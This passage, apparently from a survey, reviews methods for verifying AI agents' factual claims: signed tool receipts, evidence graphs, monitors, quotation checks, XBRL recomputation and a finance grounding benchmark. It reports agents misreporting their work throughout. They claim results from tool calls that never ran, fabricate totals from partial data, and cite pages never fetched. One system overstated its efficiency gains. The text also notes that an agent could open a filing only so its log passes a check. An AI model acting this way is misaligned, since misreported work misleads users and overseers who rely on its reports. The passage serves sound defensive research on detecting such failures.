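Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes how this works. After a tool call, the harness computes a hash of the input and another of the output. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text: the same text always gives the same hash, and changing one character almost certainly gives a different one. The harness then signs the hashes, together with the receipt's identifier, the tool's name and the time:

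$$\text{signature} = \text{HMAC}_K\big(\text{id} \,\|\, \text{tool} \,\|\, H(\text{input}) \,\|\, H(\text{output}) \,\|\, \text{time}\big)$$

Here $H$ is the hash, the bars join the items, and HMAC is a standard method of signing a message with a secret key $K$. The model receives the tool's output and the receipt's identifier but never the key. If it makes up an identifier, the harness will have no matching receipt.

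The receipt also records the number of results and some facts from the output, such as names, dates and prices. The model must label each claim in its answer, for example as a direct tool result, an inference or a statement that nothing was found, and name the receipt behind it. A program then looks up the receipt, verifies its signature and compares the recorded facts with the claim. If an agent says that the registry has no results for TAMARACK-2, the program checks that the lookup returned none.

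Basu tested the method in March 2026 on 1,800 made-up agent responses in four languages. Basu left 600 clean and inserted an error into each of the other 1,200, with 200 responses for each of six kinds of error.

| Inserted error | Caught |
|---|---|
| Reference to a tool call that never took place | 94.2% |
| False claim that a search found nothing | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact from a tool's output | 89.1% |
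| Wrong number of results | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as a tool result | 82.3% |
| Citation of a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

The checker also wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses and added less than 15 milliseconds per response. A classifier that examined only the text of the answers caught 68% of all errors, compared with 91% for receipts.

Those results are encouraging, but the inserted errors were easy to define. For instance, Basu changed "3 emails" to "5 emails" or inserted a call identifier that didn't exist. Real agents may distort a result by paraphrasing it loosely, which a comparison of counts and names can miss. The checker also missed 5.8% of the invented calls, which is odd because looking up a receipt that doesn't exist should fail every time.

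The format has two weaknesses for an auditor. In Basu's version, the signature doesn't directly cover the number of results or the extracted facts, so a careful checker would recompute them from the stored output. HMAC also uses the same key for signing and checking, so an outside auditor would need the operator's key to test a receipt, and anyone with that key can forge one. The receipts therefore protect an operator from facts the model makes up, but they don't prove anything to someone who distrusts the operator. A public-key signature would at least let outsiders test a receipt without being able to make one.

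### Linking each claim to its evidence

A long run may contain hundreds of tool calls. If the agent opened a 10-Q, an earnings release and a news story that all give $412 million, an auditor can't tell from a list of its actions which one the note relies on. For a conclusion such as "margins are improving", there may be no single number to search for.

Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues argue in *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) that action logs are too coarse because they record queries, documents and code, but not which passage supports which claim. Their main example is The AI Scientist, a system that writes machine-learning papers. It reported that it had made training more efficient, although its own results showed a 23% increase in computation. The log contained everything the system had run, yet reviewers spent hours working out how it had reached that conclusion.

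Under one proposal, an agent would build a graph as it works, linking sources to reasoning steps and reasoning steps to claims. It would label each link to show whether one item supports or contradicts the other. Agents would be judged on four measures: the share of claims that a reader can trace to sources, the share of citations that support their claims, the share of conflicts between sources that the agent reports, and the minutes an expert needs to verify a claim.

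This would help an analyst who wants to know why a note uses one revenue figure when two filings disagree. But Rasheed and colleagues illustrate their proposal with only a small worked example and do not test it at scale. The model would also write the reasoning steps in such a graph, and it may give a tidy explanation unrelated to how it reached the answer. The links from a claim to a passage are more useful because a person or a program can check them.

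*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu et al., October 2026) showed how to make such links hard to alter without detection. Its receipt records where the claim appears in the agent's output, which passage it cites, which version of the document the agent saw, and the sequence of events up to the answer. The harness hashes these together. A checker can later recompute the hash from the stored files, and if anyone has swapped one of the parts, the result won't match.

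The swap matters because a citation and a log can both be genuine without matching each other. If someone moved the evidence for the revenue figure to the hazard ratio, the filing would still exist and the log would still be intact. When Hu and colleagues moved evidence between claims like this, a checker that had the citations and a separate log detected only 18% of the swaps. Giving both records the same run number raised this to 23%, and the combined receipt raised it to 99%. Across all kinds of substitution, the checker detected 1,275 of 1,280 with the combined receipt.

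An intact receipt doesn't show whether the passage supports the claim. Hu and colleagues test that separately. Their simplest rule accepted a claim if the passage contained at least half of its words, so "revenue fell to $412 million" could pass if the passage said that revenue rose to $412 million. On 384 pairs of claims and passages, this rule accepted 32% of the unsupported claims, while a stricter rule that also checked for conflicts accepted 7%.

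The combined receipt also relies on the harness to record events accurately. Every log check assumes that the log is complete, but saved logs can omit calls that the model made. Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hearsay* that nothing in the saved record reveals these omissions.

### Results from tools that never ran

Some agents report results from tools that never ran. Gurram gave 13 models simulated tools for weather, calendars, medical records and shopping, and counted the runs in which a model stated a result although the harness had executed no tool call. This happened in none of the runs for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. These are low estimates, because the counting rule missed about a third of the cases that a language model flagged.

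Most of this happened because the harness accepted a final answer written in the same text as a tool call. It then ended the run without executing the call, so the answer contained a result the model had generated itself. Of the 469 commercial-model runs with no executed call, 462 followed this pattern. The harness could prevent this by cutting off the model's text after a tool call, or by rejecting an answer until the call has run.

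The percentages therefore apply to these models in this harness, and most of the models are from 2025 or earlier. Qwen2.5-14B made tool calls in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% with a standard tool-calling interface. Simulated tools don't seem to explain the percentages. In a smaller test with different tasks and four OpenAI models, confident answers without a successful tool call made up 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

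A log check catches this fault immediately because the trace contains no tool result, but people who judge only the answer can easily miss it. Gurram had three annotators compare 100 answers with a short description of each task. The majority disagreed with a log-based checker on 18 answers, and in eight of those the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool. The annotators had no answer key, and a reviewer who could check a revenue figure against the 10-Q would have done better.

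Gurram's results also give a reason to check a call's inputs as well as its output. When the experimenter secretly changed one input in an agent's first call, for instance from London to Manchester in a temperature lookup, the share of wrong answers rose from 52% to 75%. It was rare for an agent to notice the change and repeat the call with the correct input. A checker that only searched the trace for the reported temperature would find it and pass the answer. Gurram's checker rejects the answer because the call was for the wrong city.

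### Fabrication when a tool returns partial data

A tool that fails partway is harder to deal with than one that never ran. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford, November 2026) reports an experiment in which four agents worked on 30 tasks with files, databases and web requests. The researchers deliberately introduced nine kinds of tool fault, including refused permission, timeouts and truncated results, and compared each answer with the correct one.

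The agents confidently gave a wrong or unsupported answer in 17.3% of 2,100 runs with faults. The rate ranged from 5.5% for DeepSeek-V4 to 25.9% for Llama 3.1 8B. The kind of fault mattered more than the model. When agents lacked permission to read a file, they usually admitted they couldn't get the data, and they fabricated an answer in 15.3% of runs. When the tool returned only part of the data, they fabricated an answer in 38.3% of runs. In one example, an agent reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750 because it had received only half the rows.

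Kaynar and colleagues tested whether the returned content itself was responsible for fabrication by making the same call fail in three ways and changing only what it returned. Agents fabricated answers in 35.2% of runs after receiving misleading partial data, 19.8% after an empty result and 16.0% after a refusal. An agent can tell from an error message that something is missing, but half a table can look complete.

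They then added a monitor that could send an answer back to the agent once. It used code to check that the main values in the answer appeared in some tool output, and to recompute sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. A second language model monitored the run for mistakes and checked that the answer addressed the original question. An earlier monitor, which only asked a language model whether each answer was fabricated, had rejected almost as many correct answers as wrong ones.

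| Fabricated answers | No monitor | Full monitor | Final checks by code only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All faults | 17.3% | 10.8% | 13.4% |
| Partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% | 40.7% |

The full monitor helped overall but did little about partial data. It became active only after an error appeared, and truncated data produces no error, so it never acted in 224 of the 324 runs with partial data. Being active wouldn't have been enough to catch the $32,000 figure, because it was the correct sum of the rows the agent had received, and all of those rows were in the trace.

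Telling the agents never to fabricate a value didn't help with partial data either. It reduced fabrication across all faults to 13.7%, but the rate for partial data was 40%, slightly higher than before. An agent can't report missing rows if it hasn't noticed they are missing.

The same could easily happen with company accounts. Suppose a retrieval tool returns only the first page of a table of revenue by region, and the agent adds up the regions. A log check would pass the total. A better check would also test whether the data is complete, for example by comparing the sum with the total revenue reported elsewhere in the filing. The retrieval tool could also state how many rows the table has, so the agent and the checker could see that some were missing.

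### Figures and citations lost between agents

Many research systems divide the work among several agents. Searchers summarise web pages, researchers turn the summaries into notes, and an orchestrator writes the report from the notes. A figure may pass through three models, and any of them can change it or drop its citation.

Hirsch and colleagues find the agent at fault by testing each one against its own inputs. For a given sentence, a language model collects every passage in those inputs that supports it. If the passages don't fully support the sentence, the agent has hallucinated. If full support depends on passages that had no citation, the fault is reliance on uncited input. If the passages had citations but the agent gave none, the fault is uncited output. If the agent kept only some of the necessary citations, the fault is insufficient citations.

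When the citations for a sentence in the final report don't support it, the test starts with the agent that wrote the report. If that agent passes, the test moves back to the agent that supplied the passage, and so on until it finds an error or reaches an original document. Suppose a researcher's note gives the hazard ratio as 0.17 instead of 0.71, and the orchestrator copies the figure and its citation faithfully. The orchestrator would pass, and the test would attribute the error to the researcher.

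They applied this to three open-source systems, using 20 questions from *DeepResearch Bench*.

| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors starting at the orchestrator | Errors that were hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q (Nvidia) | 58.7% | 84.7% | about 31% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% | about 11% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% | 95% |

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in the final reports arose at the orchestrator, mostly because it lost or omitted citations. TrajectoryKit runs a small model at every stage, and its orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a source that didn't contain it.

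The orchestrator's share may be somewhat misleading because the test checks the orchestrator first and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher agent invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the test counts only the orchestrator's error. Hirsch and colleagues tested samples of each agent's own sentences and found errors in 70.8% of those written by AI-Q's researcher agents and 30.9% of those written by its orchestrator. Fixing the orchestrator might therefore expose errors from earlier stages.

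Agents that worked on one document at a time did much better. Faults appeared in 3.8% of the short extracts that AI-Q's searcher took from single pages, but in 62.0% of its summaries of several pages. One fix, suggested by this result, was to give AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead of the researchers' notes. The other was to add a sentence to the orchestrator's instructions telling it not to use information without a citation.

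On 50 questions, each fix raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The share of citations that supported their sentences rose from 88% to 94% with the extracts and to 91% with the instruction. A general score for report quality barely changed. The standard errors for supported sentences were three to four percentage points, so the five-point gain is promising but not certain.

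The method is fairly reliable. On 50 sentences, its verdict exactly matched that of human annotators 76% of the time. However, it covers only running text, and a financial report is likely to put many of its figures in tables. Anyone using it on company accounts would have to extend it to individual table cells.

### Retrieved but not necessarily used

Even a perfect log check shows only that the agent had the figure available. An agent can retrieve evidence and then ignore it. In one run from *AgenticFinBench*, the Kimi K3 agent retrieved prices showing that shares in the toy company Pop Mart had fallen about 17% since the start of 2026, then reported that they had risen 16.6%. A log check exposes this error because the answer contradicts the logged prices.

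When the answer matches the retrieval log, the log can't show whether the agent used the evidence. An agent that has to pass a log check could choose a figure from memory and then open the filing, and the log would show an ordinary lookup.

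## The view that every figure should be released with its evidence attached

Source checks and log checks usually begin after the agent has written its answer. On a third view, that is too late, and the system should show a figure only with its evidence attached. The evidence can be an exact quotation, a tagged data point from a company filing, or an identifier that leads to the right record. A program tests the evidence before anyone sees the figure.

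The main reason is that few readers have time to check every figure afterwards. If the evidence comes with the figure, a reader only has to compare two short pieces of text. *FinGround* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) describes a four-week trial in which 24 analysts used citations that named the table, row and column. They could check a figure in seconds instead of minutes, although the trial had no control group.

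*Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)* (Solatorio, 2025) describes a simple version for statistical databases. The system retrieves records, each with an identifier, a measure, a subject, a date, a value and a unit. The model attaches a record's identifier to each number it writes, and the program that displays the answer compares the number with the record. The program puts a visible mark on numbers that match and a warning on those that don't. A number without an identifier appears unmarked, so readers know it is unverified.

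How closely a figure must match its source depends on how it will be used. The World Bank put the Philippines' GDP growth for 2024 at 5.7%. A strict rule would accept only 5.7, while one that allows rounding to whole numbers would also accept 6. Solatorio suggests exact matches for drug doses and one decimal place for growth rates. The display program marks the figures that match, so the model can't mark its own. But if the model often omits identifiers, much of its answer will be unmarked, even where the numbers are right.

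An identifier alone is weak evidence for a statement. In *MedCite*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o answer biomedical questions from memory, then used a search tool to attach PubMed articles to each statement. The articles fully supported about 80% of the statements. A rule requiring only a working PMID would also have released the roughly 20% that were not fully supported.

### Exact quotations for clinical claims

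A quotation shows the reader which part of the document is supposed to support the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, tested how well fourteen models could supply quotations, using four American guidelines on blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and the prevention of heart disease. GPT-4o mini wrote 222 questions from 74 parts of the guidelines. Some were factual, some described a patient, and some were about how to discuss a treatment with a patient.

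Another model picked the relevant sections for each question, and all fourteen models received the same text. Their instructions were to answer in two or three sentences and follow each claim with a short passage copied word for word. Each answer then went through four stages:

1. A language model picked out the sentences that made a clinical claim.
2. A program checked whether a citation followed the claim.
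3. A program searched the cited section for the quotation, allowing for small differences in formatting and for an ellipsis.
4. A language model, shown only the question, the claim and its quotations, judged whether the quotations supported every part of the claim.

The table shows eight of the models. Each percentage is a share of all the claims the model made, and the last column also counts claims for which a further search found the missing evidence.

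| Model | Has a citation | Has an exact quotation | Fully supported | After further search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99.8% | 98.3% | 75.6% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.5% | 97.6% | 72.0% | 92.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
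| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 56.5% | 24.9% | 38.6% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The two lowest-ranked models, both small, failed early. GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its citations at the end of the answer, and almost a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's quotations didn't match the source. A harness can prevent altered quotations. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* (2026) describes one method, which limits the model, while it is quoting, to words that continue a passage in the source. The model can still pick a passage that doesn't support its claim.

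All of Claude Opus 5's quotations were genuine, but of the 645 claims with an exact quotation, 399 were only partly supported and two had no support. In one answer, it recommended 81 mg of aspirin a day from the twelfth week of pregnancy, but the quotation included only the dose and the purpose, not the week.

Opus 5's longer claims were part of the reason, because a longer claim has more details to support. About half of its quoted claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But Opus 5 also did worse on short claims. Its quotations fully supported 59% of those under 25 words, compared with 81% for GPT-5.4.

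The best models reached 72–78% because nearly all their claims had exact quotations and those quotations more often covered the whole claim. GPT-5 mini wrote the shortest claims of the fourteen models. GPT-5.4 wrote somewhat longer ones but gave more quotations for each claim than any other model. Partial support again accounted for most of their shortfall.

The instruction to keep quotations short probably made this worse. When Zhang and colleagues asked instead for a passage that supported every point in the claim, quotations became 27% longer and the rate of full support rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, reaching 88.6% for GPT-5 mini and 54.0% for Opus 5. This would be a good first change for anyone building such a system, since it only requires editing one instruction.

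The last column includes a further search of the sections that the model had already received. For each claim with an unsupported detail, another language model looked for a passage that stated the missing part, and a program confirmed that the passage was in the guideline. This search found confirmed passages for 316 of Opus 5's 345 such claims, raising its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. The new total may be slightly too high, because no judge checked whether the new passages supplied the missing support. Still, it suggests that most of Opus 5's details were in the guidelines and that the model had quoted too little.

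This repair selects evidence after the claim is written, so it works equally well for a claim the model wrote from memory. Only the trace or a receipt could show whether the agent had the passage before it wrote the claim.

The percentages depend somewhat on the run and the judge. Opus 5 scored about 43% in two repeat runs. With Grok 4.3 as the judge, 30% of Opus 5's quoted claims had full support, compared with 38% under the main judge. Two of the researchers labelled 70 claims and agreed with the main judge on about 90%. The test was also easier than ordinary work, because someone had written each question from a passage in the guidelines, whereas an agent searching for trial results may find nothing to quote.

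### Recomputing answers from tagged facts

Company accounts allow a stricter test. Companies attach XBRL tags to the numbers in the financial statements of their 10-Ks and 10-Qs, and each tag gives the concept, company, period and unit. A program can therefore take a number directly from the filing's data, without a model having to copy it from a table.

Hall, Shome and Eiers (2026), in *VeriFin*, built a checker on this principle. A language model proposes which inputs, period, unit and formula a question needs. A program then finds each input among the tagged facts and records its accession number and fact identifier. The formula can't come from the answer under test. It has to come from the question, from totals that the company itself has declared in its tags, from a list of standard definitions, or from the filing's text. The program accepts the answer $v$ if

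$$|f(x_1,\dots,x_n)-v| \le \tau$$

where $x_1$ to $x_n$ are the filed inputs, $f$ is the formula, and $\tau$ is half a unit in the last digit that the company reports. For example, Apple's operating expenses for fiscal 2025 were $34,550 million for research and development plus $27,601 million for selling and administration, or $62,151 million. Because Apple reports in millions, an answer may differ from this by at most half a million dollars. If an input or a formula is missing, the checker makes no decision.

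Hall and colleagues tested the checker on answers that six models gave to three sets of questions. It accepted no answer known to be wrong. The table shows the results for GPT-5.5, the most accurate of the six.

| Question set | Questions | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XBRLFiling | 600 | 560 | 0 | 37 | 0 |
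| FinanceBench (part) | 67 | 34 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| TAT-DQA (part) | 403 | 282 | 0 | 28 | 80 |

Stricter checking sometimes accepted more correct answers as well as fewer wrong ones. Of Qwen3-30B's answers on XBRLFiling, the checker accepted 304 correct ones and no wrong ones, while a language model acting as judge accepted 166 correct ones and 87 wrong ones.

The conditions were favourable, though. Hall and colleagues built XBRLFiling from the same declared totals that the checker uses, and they wrote 19 of its 59 definitions specifically for FinanceBench. They also kept only the TAT-DQA questions that had tagged filings available. On the FinanceBench questions, which more often need a definition or interpretation, the checker made no decision on 20 of 67 answers.

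A system could also release the recomputed value instead of the agent's answer. The model's memory would then have no influence on the number, but the program could use the wrong inputs. In one case, it compared a correct answer for fiscal 2025 with facts from fiscal 2026, so replacing the answer would have introduced an error. It seems safer to tell the agent what conflicts and let it try again. With such feedback, Qwen3-30B corrected 46% of its rejected XBRLFiling answers on the first attempt, compared with 6.5% after a general request to revise. The two groups contained different answers, so the comparison is rough.

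Tags can also be wrong. In an auditing task from *Herculean* (2026), an agent has to work out what a tagged value should be from the rest of the filing, because the reported value may conflict with the company's own totals. Even a correct tagged value can be used in a claim about something else.

### Documents without tags

Many of the documents an agent needs, such as earnings releases, trial press releases, and journal articles, have no such tags. Trial registries are an exception, since they store any posted results in separate fields.

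The checker built by Guan and colleagues shows how much difference the tags make. On XBRLFiling, where it could use them, it rejected 94 of 96 wrong answers. On two other question sets, it had only a passage and a table. On one, 89.0% of the answers it accepted were correct, compared with 83.9% without any check. On the other, the share rose from 90.9% to 92.1%, and the checker rejected only four wrong answers.

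Guo and colleagues' system checks answers directly against tables. It splits each answer into claims and sorts them by type. For a calculated figure such as a profit margin, it chooses one of 47 formulas, finds the inputs in table cells and repeats the calculation. It then rewrites unsupported claims with a citation to the cell. On one set of questions, 3.6% of its claims were unsupported, compared with 11.3% for GPT-4o given the same retrieved documents.

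The checks on calculated figures are looser than those on tagged facts. The system accepts a calculated figure within 0.5% of its own result, so for $412 million an error of about $2 million would pass. In a separate test, it caught only 71% of wrong values within 5% of the truth, which are the errors a reader is least likely to notice. Rewriting claims introduced a new error into about 4% of them.

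*FinSAgent* (Chi, Tai and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on finding evidence, which a system must do before it can attach any. Five agents search company filings for different kinds of evidence, such as financial figures or legal risks. Each first receives summaries of the relevant filings so that it can search with the companies' own terms. A ranking model then gives a lower rank to standard wording that appears in many companies' reports.

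People with a finance background judged 66% of this system's answers fully correct, compared with 52% and 40% for two other multi-agent systems. But the share of relevant passages the system found ranged from 83% on one set of questions to 40% on a set about the carmaker Zeekr, so a rule that withheld every claim without evidence would have left large gaps in the answers about Zeekr. The system doesn't recompute figures, and Chi and colleagues name numerical precision as their main unsolved problem.

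### A release rule for the invented note

These methods can be combined into a rule for the note on the drug company. Before the system releases a figure, the agent has to fill in a record like this:

| Field | Revenue | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Value and unit | $412 million | 0.71 (no unit) |
| Subject | The company, by its SEC identifier | TAMARACK-2, by NCT number |
| Measure | Total revenue, by XBRL concept | First admission for heart failure, drug against placebo |
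| Period | The three months covered by the 10-Q | The follow-up in the main analysis |
| Document | Accession number | PMID |
| Evidence | Identifier of the tagged fact | Passage copied from the article |

For revenue, the program looks up the filing and the tagged fact, then compares the company, concept, period and unit with the record. A figure of $412 million would pass if the filing gave $411,870 thousand, but fail if it gave $412,640 thousand, which rounds to $413 million.

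The note's figure of $398 million for the final quarter of last year does not have its own tagged fact, so the agent has to supply the subtraction and the two tagged facts used in it. The program then releases the figure with both sources.

For the hazard ratio, the program checks that the PMID belongs to the cited article, that the passage appears in that article, and that the passage contains 0.71. Suppose the passage reads "The hazard ratio was 0.71." It passes these checks but doesn't name the outcome or the two groups, so a judge given only the claim and the passage should return partial support. The agent then searches the article again and adds the preceding sentence, which names the outcome and the groups, and the claim passes.

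What happens after a failure should depend on the reason:

| Reason for failure | Response |
|---|---|
| The identifier leads to the wrong record or to none | Search again for the right document |
| The passage supports only part of the claim | Search the same document again, or shorten the claim |
| The site blocks the program, or the search finds nothing | After a fixed number of attempts, mark the figure as unsourced |
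| The document gives a different figure | Withhold the figure and show a reviewer the conflict |

If the agent remembered 0.71 but gave the PMID of an unrelated article, the first response would probably repair the citation. If the article reported 0.79, the system would withhold 0.71. If the article were behind a paywall and its abstract left out the result, the reader would see 0.71 marked as unsourced, even though it was correct. An operator could withhold that figure too, for example if a doctor might use it to choose a treatment.

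### What withholding costs

Withholding unsupported figures can remove many correct ones. Guan and colleagues ran their checker on 357 answers from finance agents, of which 167 were correct. Their published counts imply that it accepted 69 of the correct answers and 21 of the wrong ones. A system that released only accepted answers would have blocked 169 wrong answers, but also 98 of the 167 correct ones.

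Guo and colleagues found that their system's answers were 7.4 percentage points less accurate when it removed unsupported claims instead of rewriting them. They still offer removal as an option for regulated work, where a gap in a report may do less harm than an error introduced by rewriting.

Some kinds of figures would be withheld more often than others. Figures from the main financial statements would usually pass, because companies tag them. An adjusted profit figure from an earnings release or a trial result behind a paywall would be less likely to pass. Readers could mistake the resulting gaps for a lack of news about the company or the drug, so they should be able to see the record of withheld figures, with the reason for each.

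Whether withholding is worthwhile depends largely on how often the agent is wrong. In Guan and colleagues' test, more than half of the answers were wrong, and the checker blocked 169 wrong answers and 98 correct ones. Withholding is worthwhile there if a wrong answer does at least 0.6 times as much harm as a correct one does good. GPT-5.5 made three errors on the 600 XBRLFiling questions. Hall and colleagues' checker caught all three but also rejected 37 correct answers, so a wrong answer would have to do about 12 times as much harm as a correct one does good for withholding to be worthwhile. That may well be true of a drug dose or a figure in a regulatory filing. For an analyst's first draft, it would be better to show all 40 rejected figures with a warning and let the analyst look them up.

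## True figures the agent never retrieved, and whether they count as errors

Suppose the note on the drug company gives quarterly revenue of $412 million, the cited 10-Q reports the same figure, and the trace shows that the agent never opened the filing. If a figure only has to be true, this one is not an error. An investor who acts on the note makes or loses the same amount however the agent got the number. Rejecting the figure would leave a gap in the note or require a search that returns the same number. As models get better at remembering figures, that search would be wasted more often.

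A figure recalled from memory may be out of date, because a model's knowledge stops at the end of its training and companies sometimes restate old results. If the company later changed the quarter's revenue to $405 million, the old 10-Q would still show $412 million and the citation would still pass. An agent that searched might have found the restatement. A hazard ratio can also change when researchers publish a longer follow-up of the same trial.

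The argument also assumes that somebody has confirmed the figure. Until then, the reader has a number that may or may not be right, and confirming it takes the same work whether or not the agent did any. "It was true" is a fair defence of a note that someone has checked, but it doesn't help an operator decide whether to release an unchecked one.

A reviewer can't trace a wrong figure to its source if the agent produced it from memory. If the agent had instead copied it from the wrong quarter's filing, the reviewer would know to check the other figures from that filing.

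### A benchmark that asks both questions

*AgenticFinBench*, published in November 2026, assesses whether the trace supports a claim separately from whether the claim is true. Its 230 tasks come from real requests to financial agents, 189 in Chinese and 41 in English. Experts removed personal details and unclear questions but mostly kept the original wording. The tasks range from "Are the Nasdaq 100 and QQQ two different ETFs?" to a full valuation of a Chinese food company. None of them has a reference answer.

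The researchers tested 18 configurations, each combining a model, a harness and a level of reasoning effort. The configurations produced 4,140 answers containing about 233,000 factual claims. An AI auditor first checked each claim against the log, then decided whether it was true. For the second step, it used reliable material from the trace if there was enough and searched elsewhere if there wasn't. It had to open a source before relying on it, because a search snippet counted only as a lead. It could refute a claim only with evidence that explicitly conflicted with it for the same period. If it found no evidence either way, the claim stayed unverified.

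| Outcome | Does the trace support the claim? | Is the claim true? |
|---|---|---|
| Grounded | Yes | Any verdict |
| Verified but ungrounded | No | Confirmed |
| Unverified | No | Not settled |
| Hallucinated | No | Refuted |

Two answers to the same question illustrate the table's middle rows. A user asked why the fees of Charter Hall, a property group, dry up when the cost of capital is high. GPT-6 Astra explained that the cost of capital includes both lenders' interest and the return that investors demand. This is correct, but the agent had retrieved nothing that supported it, so the claim was verified but ungrounded. Kimi K3 wrote that core property yields 5–5.5% in such conditions. Most of the evidence pointed to higher yields, though some prime deals were near 5%, and the auditor could neither confirm nor refute the range.

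Under the rule about periods, a claim that revenue was $412 million in the second quarter is true even if third-quarter results are already out. If the agent calls $412 million the latest quarterly revenue, the auditor judges the claim by the date of the answer and can refute it. An agent that remembers old results and labels them with the right quarter will therefore do well on truth while giving an investor outdated figures.

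Senior financial experts labelled 1,372 of the ungrounded claims without knowing which model had written them. The auditor's verdict on truth matched their final verdict 91.6% of the time. Two experts working separately agreed 90.3% of the time, so the auditor could hardly be expected to do much better. But a disagreement rate of 8% is large compared with the reported hallucination rates, which range from 0.03% to 2.38% of claims. The researchers rechecked every refuted claim before penalising it, which protects agents from being wrongly penalised but would not catch false claims that the auditor had wrongly confirmed. The lowest hallucination rates may therefore be too low.

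### When an alarm is false

The second stage confirmed between 42.72% and 91.45% of the ungrounded claims, depending on the configuration. The lowest and highest shares came from two agents that behave in almost opposite ways. A simpler audit that stopped after the first stage would call every ungrounded claim a hallucination, including the ones the second stage confirmed.

| | GPT-6 Astra on Codex CLI | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash on Pi |
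|---|---|---|
| Claims per answer | 32 | 127 |
| Grounded | 83.83% | 96.54% |
| Verified but ungrounded | 14.78% | 1.48% |
| Unverified | 1.36% | 1.37% |
| Hallucinated | 0.03% | 0.62% |
| Answers with at least one hallucination | 0.9% | 41.7% |

The DeepSeek agent had the highest share of grounded claims of all 18 configurations, so an auditor who read only traces would rank it first. Yet 96 of its 230 answers contained a hallucination, compared with two of GPT-6 Astra's, the fewest of any configuration. This is partly because the DeepSeek agent's answers made four times as many claims, which gave them more chances to include a false one. But even per claim, it hallucinated roughly 20 times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

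Out of every 100 GPT-6 Astra claims flagged as ungrounded, about 91 would be true, eight would be impossible to settle, and fewer than one would be false. For the DeepSeek agent, roughly 43 would be true, 39 impossible to settle, and 18 false. A flag is therefore weak evidence that a GPT-6 Astra claim is false, but a fairly serious warning about a claim from the DeepSeek agent. An operator can't know which kind of agent is running without first checking a good number of its claims against outside evidence.

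GPT-6 Astra's record is the best evidence for the view that a true figure is not an error even if the agent never retrieved it, but it may overstate how well the model remembers numbers. The published rates combine figures with definitions and explanations, and the definition of cost of capital is much easier to remember correctly than a small company's revenue in one quarter. The share of ungrounded claims that turn out false could well be higher for figures alone.

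Calling these flags false alarms also assumes that they are meant to find false statements. A compliance officer would want to see the flags even when the figures are true. The two sides can accept all of these numbers and still disagree, because they want the flags for different purposes.

The benchmark's overall quality score doesn't penalise a true claim that the agent never retrieved. It deducts between 3 and 25 points out of 100 for a factual error found by the audit, depending on how much damage the error does, even if the trace supports it. Counting such errors moved the DeepSeek agent from first place to fourth. Where the scores with and without the audit ranked two answers in opposite orders, experts agreed with the audited score 66.1% of the time and the unaudited one 19.9%. Finance professionals evidently mind false facts, but this comparison doesn't show whether they also mind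 missing provenance, because neither score penalised it.

### Why claims go unretrieved

Agents more often made true claims they had not retrieved when the questions were easy. Averaged over the 18 configurations, 36% of claims were verified but ungrounded at each of the two easier levels of difficulty, compared with 16% and 13% at the two harder levels. Hallucinations were more common on hard questions, appearing in 19.6% of answers to the hardest questions and 12.2% of answers to the easiest. The most likely explanation for the ungrounded claims is that agents usually know the answers to easy questions already and so skip the search.

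The choice of harness also made a large difference. The researchers ran three models in each of three harnesses, and the table gives results for all nine pairs.

| Model | Harness | Answers with no recorded tool call | Claims verified but ungrounded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex CLI | 7.0% | 17.20% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Pi | 15.2% | 15.45% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | DSH | 23.9% | 34.97% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Codex CLI | 2.6% | 5.33% |
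| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Pi | 0.4% | 1.48% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DSH | 6.1% | 17.25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Codex CLI | 56.5% | 17.28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Pi | 5.7% | 12.18% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | DSH | 33.0% | 46.91% |

To compare the influence of the harness and the model, the researchers subtracted each question's average rate of verified but ungrounded claims and measured how much of the remaining variation went with each factor. The harness accounted for 28.6% and the model for 8.8%. Most of the harness effect seems to come from DSH, which had the highest rate with every model. The harnesses differed in both instructions and tools, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered. The large harness effect is still good news for operators, because a harness is usually easier to change than a model. The harness had far less influence on the overall quality of the answers, where it explained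 2.4% of the variation and the model explained 3.7%.

Claude Opus 5.5 on Codex CLI can't have answered more than half the questions from memory, even though 56.5% of its answers have no recorded tool call. Only 8.3% of its answers had no grounded claim, so at least 48% had supporting evidence in the trace but no recorded tool call. The count probably missed some calls because this configuration needed an adapter to connect Anthropic's model to OpenAI's harness. For the other pairs in the table, the share of answers with no recorded call is never much higher than the share with no grounded claim, so those counts are more believable.

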